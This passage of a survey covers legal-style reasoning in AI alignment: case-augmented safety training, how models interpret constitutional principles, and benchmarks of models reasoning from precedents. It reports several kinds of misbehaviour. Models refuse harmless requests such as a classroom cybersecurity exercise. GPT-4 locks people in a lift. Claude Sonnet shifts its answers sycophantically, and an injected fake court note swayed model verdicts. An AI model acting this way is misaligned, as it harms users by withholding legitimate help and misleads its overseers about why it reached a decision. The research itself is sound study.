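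### Rewarding a refusal that comes with reasoning

OpenAI trains some of its models to reason through detailed safety rules before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that long rules can make a model too rigid. They imagine a teacher who sets a cybersecurity exercise on a simple website that the students host themselves. A model with a blanket rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, although the exercise is harmless.

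They first compared two kinds of prompt on three open models, one with detailed rules on 12 categories of harm and the other with short rules and illustrative cases. When nobody was trying to trick the models, the prompt with cases produced the fewest harmful answers in all three. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 0.6% of harmful requests with no safety prompt, 2.6% with detailed rules and 0.3% with cases. For Deepthought-8B, a model that reasons before answering, the figures were 6.2%, 1.6% and 0.3%. Detailed rules made all three models less helpful with safe requests. But both prompts generally made the two Llama models easier to trick.

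Training gave a similar result. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B on 500 harmful requests, with reasoning based either on detailed rules or on short rules and cases. After training on detailed rules, Llama complied with 1.8% of harmful requests and Deepthought with 2.9%. After training on short rules and cases, both complied with 0.3%.

The versions with cases also had much shorter rules. Jin and colleagues did not test short rules without cases, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the shorter rules. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, explaining the values behind a safety rule worked better than adding subrules, which suggests that long lists of rules may be part of the problem.

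Jin and colleagues then developed case-augmented deliberative alignment, or CADA. They again used 500 harmful requests. For each one, the model sees the short rules and relevant cases, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, which earns a reward:

- −1 for complying with the request
- 0 for refusing without any reasoning
- 1 for refusing with reasoning

During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour so that it remains useful. Jin and colleagues compared CADA with the original models and with two other ways of training on the same kind of reasoning. One was ordinary fine-tuning, and the other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which here taught the model to prefer a reasoned refusal to a bare one. They tested each version on three standard collections of harmful requests, and on safe requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill"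 a running computer program:

| Model and training | Harmful requests answered: StrongREJECT | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Safe requests refused: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.6% | 1.5% | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 0.3% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 0.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, CADA | 0.2% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Deepthought-8B, original | 6.2% | 13.5% | 25.8% | 11.2% |
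| Deepthought-8B, fine-tuning | 0.3% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Deepthought-8B, DPO | 2.8% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| Deepthought-8B, CADA | 0.2% | 2.6% | 9.0% | 8.8% |

CADA has the best figure in every column for both models, and scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge barely changed. Harmful answers fell sharply for Deepthought, which had more room to improve. Needless refusals fell modestly, by 1.1 percentage points for Llama and 2.4 for Deepthought. CADA also made both models harder to trick, though doing so is still far from impossible. Because all the trained versions in the table used cases, the results are more direct evidence for the reinforcement learning than for using cases instead of rules.

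The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, so a refusal justified by something irrelevant, such as the day of the week, would still earn the full reward. Jin and colleagues considered having another model grade the reasoning, but found that reasoning that led to a refusal was generally sensible. The reward also doesn't encourage the model to compare a request with the cases it has seen. In the sample outputs they print, the model mentions possible harm and illegality but no earlier case.

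The training requests also leave out the kind of problem that motivated the method. The model should refuse all 500, so it is never rewarded for distinguishing the teacher's exercise from a real attack. CADA's cases work more like illustrations than precedents. The method has no explicit test for distinguishing cases and no rule for cases that support different decisions. It produces a written reason but keeps no record of which reasons count, so a later decision has nothing to be consistent with.

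### Agreeing on how to read a principle

Cases would be less necessary if principles were clearer. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of how unclear principles can be. They asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

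Ambiguity in written principles can also affect training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticizes and revises answers using written principles. A model also judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and these judgements replace human preferences. If a principle has several reasonable readings, the trained model learns whichever one the judging model used.

To measure how often this might matter, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked five open models whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on universal equality and one on acting solely for humanity's benefit, they failed to agree in more than 85%.

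Courts limit this kind of disagreement partly through canons, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He and colleagues wrote 12 similar instructions for the models. Under one, a model reads a rule narrowly and keeps to its wording. Under another, it reads the rule broadly in the light of its purpose. They gave all five models the same instruction and measured their disagreement by its entropy:

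D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of models that output verdict y. If the only verdicts are yes and no, D is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues tested instructions for how to read a rule on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no such instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. They also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until simulated readers agreed more often. Both methods made the judgements significantly more consistent.

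Consistent judgements may still be wrong. Five models that approved every answer, good or bad, would have an entropy of zero. Canons also need interpreting, and Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that they are general rules themselves. A model told to follow a rule's purpose still has to work out what the purpose of "universal equality" is. The entropy measure could still help people who build case repositories choose conversations for human rulings. A conversation on which the five models split three to two is a better candidate than one on which they all agree.

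### Why Caputo wants both

Caputo argues that cases make a principle more predictable. If a developer only tells a model to be just, the model's training data mostly determines what "just" means. Adding decisions that people consider just gives the model something more definite to extend to new cases.

But cases are not enough either. Caputo, following Sunstein, says that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways, so a model needs to know which similarities matter. For example, some people take off a head covering to pray and others put one on, both to show piety. These practices look like contradictory precedents to anyone who doesn't know that they express the same value. A developer could in theory supply enough cases to make the pattern obvious, but Caputo thinks they would have to cover almost every possible situation.

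Caputo objects that experts choose the dimensions in Feng and colleagues' repository before the public sees a case, so the public can judge only the differences that experts already thought important. Caputo would instead let members of the public choose principles, have a language model invent situations to which those principles might apply, and ask people to judge the situations and explain their answers. If people who chose different principles reach the same answer, the developer has found one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements.

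This proposal would record reasons, which the repository does not. But the language model would still choose the dimensions, because it would select which facts to vary when it invented the situations. Expert suggestions also have some value. A lawyer would ask early on whether the advertisers share data with the company, which few people who play mobile games would think to ask. A repository could take suggestions from both groups and record where each came from.

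Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue more broadly for borrowing from law. They say developers could train AI systems to obey legal rules, adapt legal methods of interpretation, or copy legal structures such as the duty of loyalty. They argue that law is more detailed than most AI specifications because courts have to apply it to real disputes, and that it has established ways of weighing values against each other. They treat legal alignment as a minimum standard that other methods should supplement.

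Kolt and colleagues also emphasize the duty to give reasons. In American administrative law, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. Chen and Zhang's method could similarly require annotators to name the difference whenever they mark a case as inapplicable. Reasons from a language model would be less reliable because, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, current explanations of AI outputs often fail to give the real reasons for them.

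### Examples in published constitutions

Developers' own documents already contain some cases. According to Kolt and colleagues, early AI specifications were short and gave few concrete applications, and newer ones are longer and more complex. But they say OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, still illustrates a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few brief scenarios. The Model Spec also ranks its rules in a "chain of command", which settles some conflicts but leaves hard questions about which values should come first.

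*Open problems with Claude's constitution* discusses an example from Claude's current constitution in which a business that uses Claude in its product tells it to speak only in formal English, and a user then wants to speak French. The business may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers speak other languages, or it may have wanted English whatever language the user speaks. The commentary advises businesses to say explicitly whether such an instruction still applies when a user switches language. The example works like one of HYPO's hypotheticals because it exposes a question that the instruction's wording leaves open. It offers much less guidance about a user who writes in English and asks for slang.

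Some people want Anthropic to go further in this direction. In a podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss whether a body of "case law" could develop around the constitution. Askell leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality, and the other two work at Lawfare, a publication about law and security. In Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026), an outside adviser on rewriting the constitution recounts telling the company to borrow more from case law and to think of the Talmud as well as the Torah. The Torah is the founding text of Jewish law, and the Talmud records rabbis' arguments about how to apply that law.

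Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, has a different emphasis. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026), speaking only for himself, he says that such a document matters most for creating and grading training data. He adds that a model need not treat the document as a law, and that it may be better understood as a guide to raising the model. On this view, a worked example helps form the model's general character but need not bind the model in the next similar case, and a single example may influence many answers that look nothing like it. The drawback is that a user who gets a surprising answer can't easily show that it departs from an earlier one.

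Case law would also need someone to decide what the cases mean. Lawfare notes that no independent body settles disputes over how to read Claude's constitution. Anthropic could still publish its own rulings on disputed answers, as labour arbitrators do. Users and outside researchers could then check whether Claude's later answers were consistent with those rulings, even if the company kept the power to overrule itself.

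## Tests of language models on reasoning from cases

CADA rewards a model for refusing with reasons, whatever those reasons are. This would be less of a problem if language models already compared cases well and their written reasons determined their answers. HYPO and CATO had explicit procedures for finding a difference between cases, working out which side it helps and answering the other side's argument. Researchers can now test whether models that learned from text can do the same.

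### Finding the differences that matter

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) turned CATO's way of distinguishing cases into a test with three levels. In their example, Company B took no security measures and lost a trade-secret lawsuit against a former employee. Company A is now suing a former employee. It also took no security measures, and it had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but this employee knew the information was confidential. The employee's lawyer cites Company B's defeat.

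1. At the first level, the model lists the differences that Company A can use to distinguish the precedent. The employee's knowledge is the only one, because the waiver makes Company A's position worse than Company B's.
2. At the second level, the model gets one difference and decides whether one side can emphasize it and the other can downplay it. The employee's knowledge shows notice of confidentiality. Nothing in Company B's case supports that conclusion, so Company A can emphasize the difference and the employee can't downplay it.
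3. At the third level, the model lists every significant difference, meaning every one that a side can emphasize and its opponent can't downplay.

The last two levels require tracing links through CATO's factor hierarchy. Some links are weak, and a weak link doesn't count if the other side has a factor with a strong link to the same conclusion.

Each level had 253 problems, with four factors in each case. The prompts supplied the factors, the definitions and a worked example, and for the last two levels the hierarchy as well. A program that applies the rules produced the correct answers. Lists had to match exactly, so a model that found three of four significant differences scored zero, the same as a model that found none. All six models scored 100% at the first level. Their other scores were:

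| Model | Role of one difference | Every significant difference | Expected for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30% | 0% | 1% |

The last column estimates how much of the drop comes from exact matching. It assumes that errors are independent and that each problem has four differences, like one the researchers discuss in detail. Exact matching could explain most of the drop for Qwen3 with reasoning, but not for GPT-5. Two four-factor cases can have at most eight differences, and even with that many, GPT-5 should have scored about 52%. GPT-5 could judge one difference well but often failed when it had to find and judge them all. But the researchers generated the problems for each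 level separately, so the third set may also have been harder.

In one such failure, gpt-oss-120b listed identical products as a significant difference because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same conclusions. It had missed the defendant's invasive techniques, which supported one of those conclusions by another route. The explanation reads like a correct use of the rules, so a reader would have to trace the hierarchy to find the error.

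Longer reasoning was no more reliable. At the second level, GPT-5's reasoning averaged 4,456 tokens (words or parts of words) on problems it got wrong and 3,081 on those it got right. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, though Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that harder problems cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Reasoning still helped overall, since Qwen3 did far better with it than without it.

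All six models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. The test also requires no legal judgement, because an ordinary program can solve every problem. A developer could let that program trace the hierarchy and use a language model only to read the cases.

### Getting factors out of ordinary text

SMILE lost most of its accuracy in reading the cases. In October 2026, Zhang and Ashley used classifiers called linear probes to detect CATO's factors inside three small language models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over a short passage and trained a probe on the result. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and uses the total to classify a factor as present or absent. Training changes only the probe's weights,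 not the language model.

The researchers then tried to find each factor in a much smaller part of the model using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured how often a passage with the factor scored higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. In each model's middle layer, five randomly chosen features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. The best single feature averaged about 0.95, and the best five about 0.99.

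The wording of the passages helps explain why simple word counts did about as well as the probes. The paper prints four examples of a plaintiff who took no security measures, and three of them contain the phrase "no access controls".

The features also blur some distinctions that matter to lawyers. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best detector of two factors: that someone could reverse engineer the product, and that the defendant had done so. Zhang and Ashley propose testing passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. They also suggest suppressing a feature to see whether the model's output changes. This second test could help check a model's stated reason for a decision. If the stated reason for deciding for the plaintiff is the security measures, suppressing the matching feature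 should affect the decision.

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid coding the past cases beforehand. It builds on AA-CBR, in which past cases attack one another. The user lists the factors in the new case. A language model then reads each past case, written in ordinary prose, and checks whether the new case's factors cover everything in it. If they do, the model picks out the factors that the past case contains, and AA-CBR decides the new case. The full text of the past cases can stay private.

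The researchers tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as a stable job or missed payments. Each new application had ten past cases. They compared the combined system with a single prompt that contained all the cases, with or without AA-CBR's rules. The correct answer was the one AA-CBR would give if every case were coded perfectly. These are the results for GPT-4o, already an old model by then, when the default was to reject the application:

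| Factors in the new case | Combined system | Single prompt with rules | Single prompt without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 64% | 54% |
| 8 | 74% | 52% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 28% | 18% |

The combined system appears to improve as cases get more complicated, but its hardest step also gets easier. When a new case has all ten factors, every past case applies, so the model can't wrongly accept an irrelevant one. With six factors, only about one past case in 16 applies, and the model accepted too many, which is a serious fault in a program meant to reason from precedents. By chance, about half of these new cases would have no applicable precedent, which makes the default outcome correct. A system that always rejected the application would therefore have done much better than 24%.

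The single prompts had a different problem, which is that a model may not use the method it is given. The version with rules told the model to ignore whether a factor was good or bad for the applicant, but the model sometimes counted the good and bad factors anyway. In the combined system, AA-CBR's chain of attacks does produce the decision. But the explanation can be wrong about the facts, because the model extracted the factors correctly only about 80% of the time, even from past cases that did apply.

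### Does a cited authority affect the verdict?

A judgment usually names the statute or precedent behind it, and language models can easily imitate this. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the authority affects the verdict. They told seven open models to name the authority they relied on, then replaced it and checked whether the verdict changed. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model is asked first whether this violates the right to private life, and then whether it violates the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. A model whose verdict depends on the legal question would probably answer yes and then no.

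| Material | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The article of the convention | 31% to 59% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law the opinion might concern | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality contracts | The obligation the contract might contain | 43% to 50% |
| Excerpts from US judgments | The name of the cited case | 0% to 22% |

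The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, so a correct name is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. Showing that the models ignored the authority is harder. In the first three tasks, replacing the authority also changes the question, and the same verdict may be right both times. In the last task, the researchers replaced only the case name with "Doe v. Roe", and a careful lawyer might also give the same answer because the surrounding text explains what the case decided.

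The researchers therefore looked separately at contract questions whose correct answers differed, of which there were 12 for each model. Verdicts changed in 50% to 67% of these. A model that paid no attention to the obligation would never have changed its verdict, so the models were using it to some extent. Ordinary mistakes could account for the rest. On the full set of contracts, the models were right 58% to 77% of the time. If a model is right 77% of the time and its errors are independent, its two verdicts will differ when both are right or both are wrong:

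0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

The same calculation for a model that is right 58% of the time gives 0.51. Both figures are close to the range that Sadhu and colleagues found, so the contract results could have arisen without the models citing an obligation and then disregarding it. Most of the comparisons also used 30 cases per model, which leaves wide margins of error.

The researchers also inserted a fake note from the court registry into the facts of the human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict 73% to 96% of the time. Many of these verdicts would have been the same without the note, which changed the outcome in 19% to 41% of cases. This is still worrying, because the model's explanation may discuss the correct article and give a reader no hint that the note decided the case.

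*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.4, on European human rights cases. Three people rated the model's written assessments of 22 cases, partly on whether each of four expected steps was present. Ratings like these can show whether an argument is complete, but not whether the verdict depended on it. To test that, a developer has to change something the argument relies on and run the model again, as was done with the classifiers that ignored a claimant's age.

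### Judges that hear both sides

HYPO argued for both sides and left the decision to a person. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had language models make the decision. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed, so neither outcome was clearly wrong. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges.

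Each advocate argued for either side at random. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, every advocate would win about half of the time. Against that baseline, these are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Wins for the better advocate in the most uneven pairing | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
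| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A judge should respond to good arguments, so a win rate of exactly 50% would not be ideal. GPT-5-nano came closest to 50%, but it changed its verdict more than half of the time when the two sides swapped places. This suggests that it came closest because it could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one. Some of the changes in the second column are random. Without arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could differ in up to 15% of cases by chance. Claude Sonnet was 97% consistent without arguments, so chance would explain at most 6 percentage points of its 18% rate of change.

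The legal content of an argument seems to matter as well as its style. In all eight comparisons, a model given a summary of the real arguments beat the same model without one, though usually by a small margin. It is less clear that model judges and lawyers find the same things persuasive. Two law graduates and the model judges all ranked GPT-5.1 as the most persuasive advocate, but only the model judges ranked GPT-4o last. The graduates also agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so there was no firm human standard to compare the model judges against.

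Claude Sonnet switched sides 11% of the time in the last column, but 55% of the time when the prompt also included its own earlier answer. Under the reason model, a court's earlier decision limits what it may do next, but here a reminder of the earlier decision made Claude Sonnet more likely to abandon it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They also noticed that the party a judge named on its last line occasionally seemed inconsistent with the reasoning above it.

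A developer who uses a model to choose between two answers can at least check whether their order affects the verdict by running the model on each pair twice, once in each order. If the verdict changes, the developer can send the pair to a person. This is similar to HYPO's option of making no prediction, though it requires a second run.

### When do two answers contradict each other?

Consistency across separate questions is harder to measure. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts that emphasized duty, three that emphasized consequences and three that emphasized character. With help from another model, they translated the answers into logical statements and looked for conflicts within each set of three.

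Their headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%, which comes from seven of the nine pairs of answers to one dilemma under the prompts about duty. Across the whole study, the detailed results show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Some of those conflicts are doubtful. In the dilemma with the highest rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. In one prompt, Nokhiz and colleagues described the lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful and asked whether it was right. In another, they described the opposite action, telling the truth, as rigid rule-following and asked whether that was right. Meta's Llama model replied to both that the lie could be compassionate. The researchers still counted a conflict, because in one answer the choice depended on motives and consequences, while in the other it depended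 on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would see these as similar points.

Horty's reason model suggests a clearer test. For each answer, a researcher would record the decision, the consideration that justified it and the considerations on the other side. Two answers would conflict only if they set opposite priorities in the same kind of case, such as comfort over honesty in one and honesty over comfort in the other. Llama's two answers would pass, but only because both amount to "it depends" and give neither consideration priority. A developer who wants a model to keep to the priorities in its earlier answers would first have to make it choose between the considerations.
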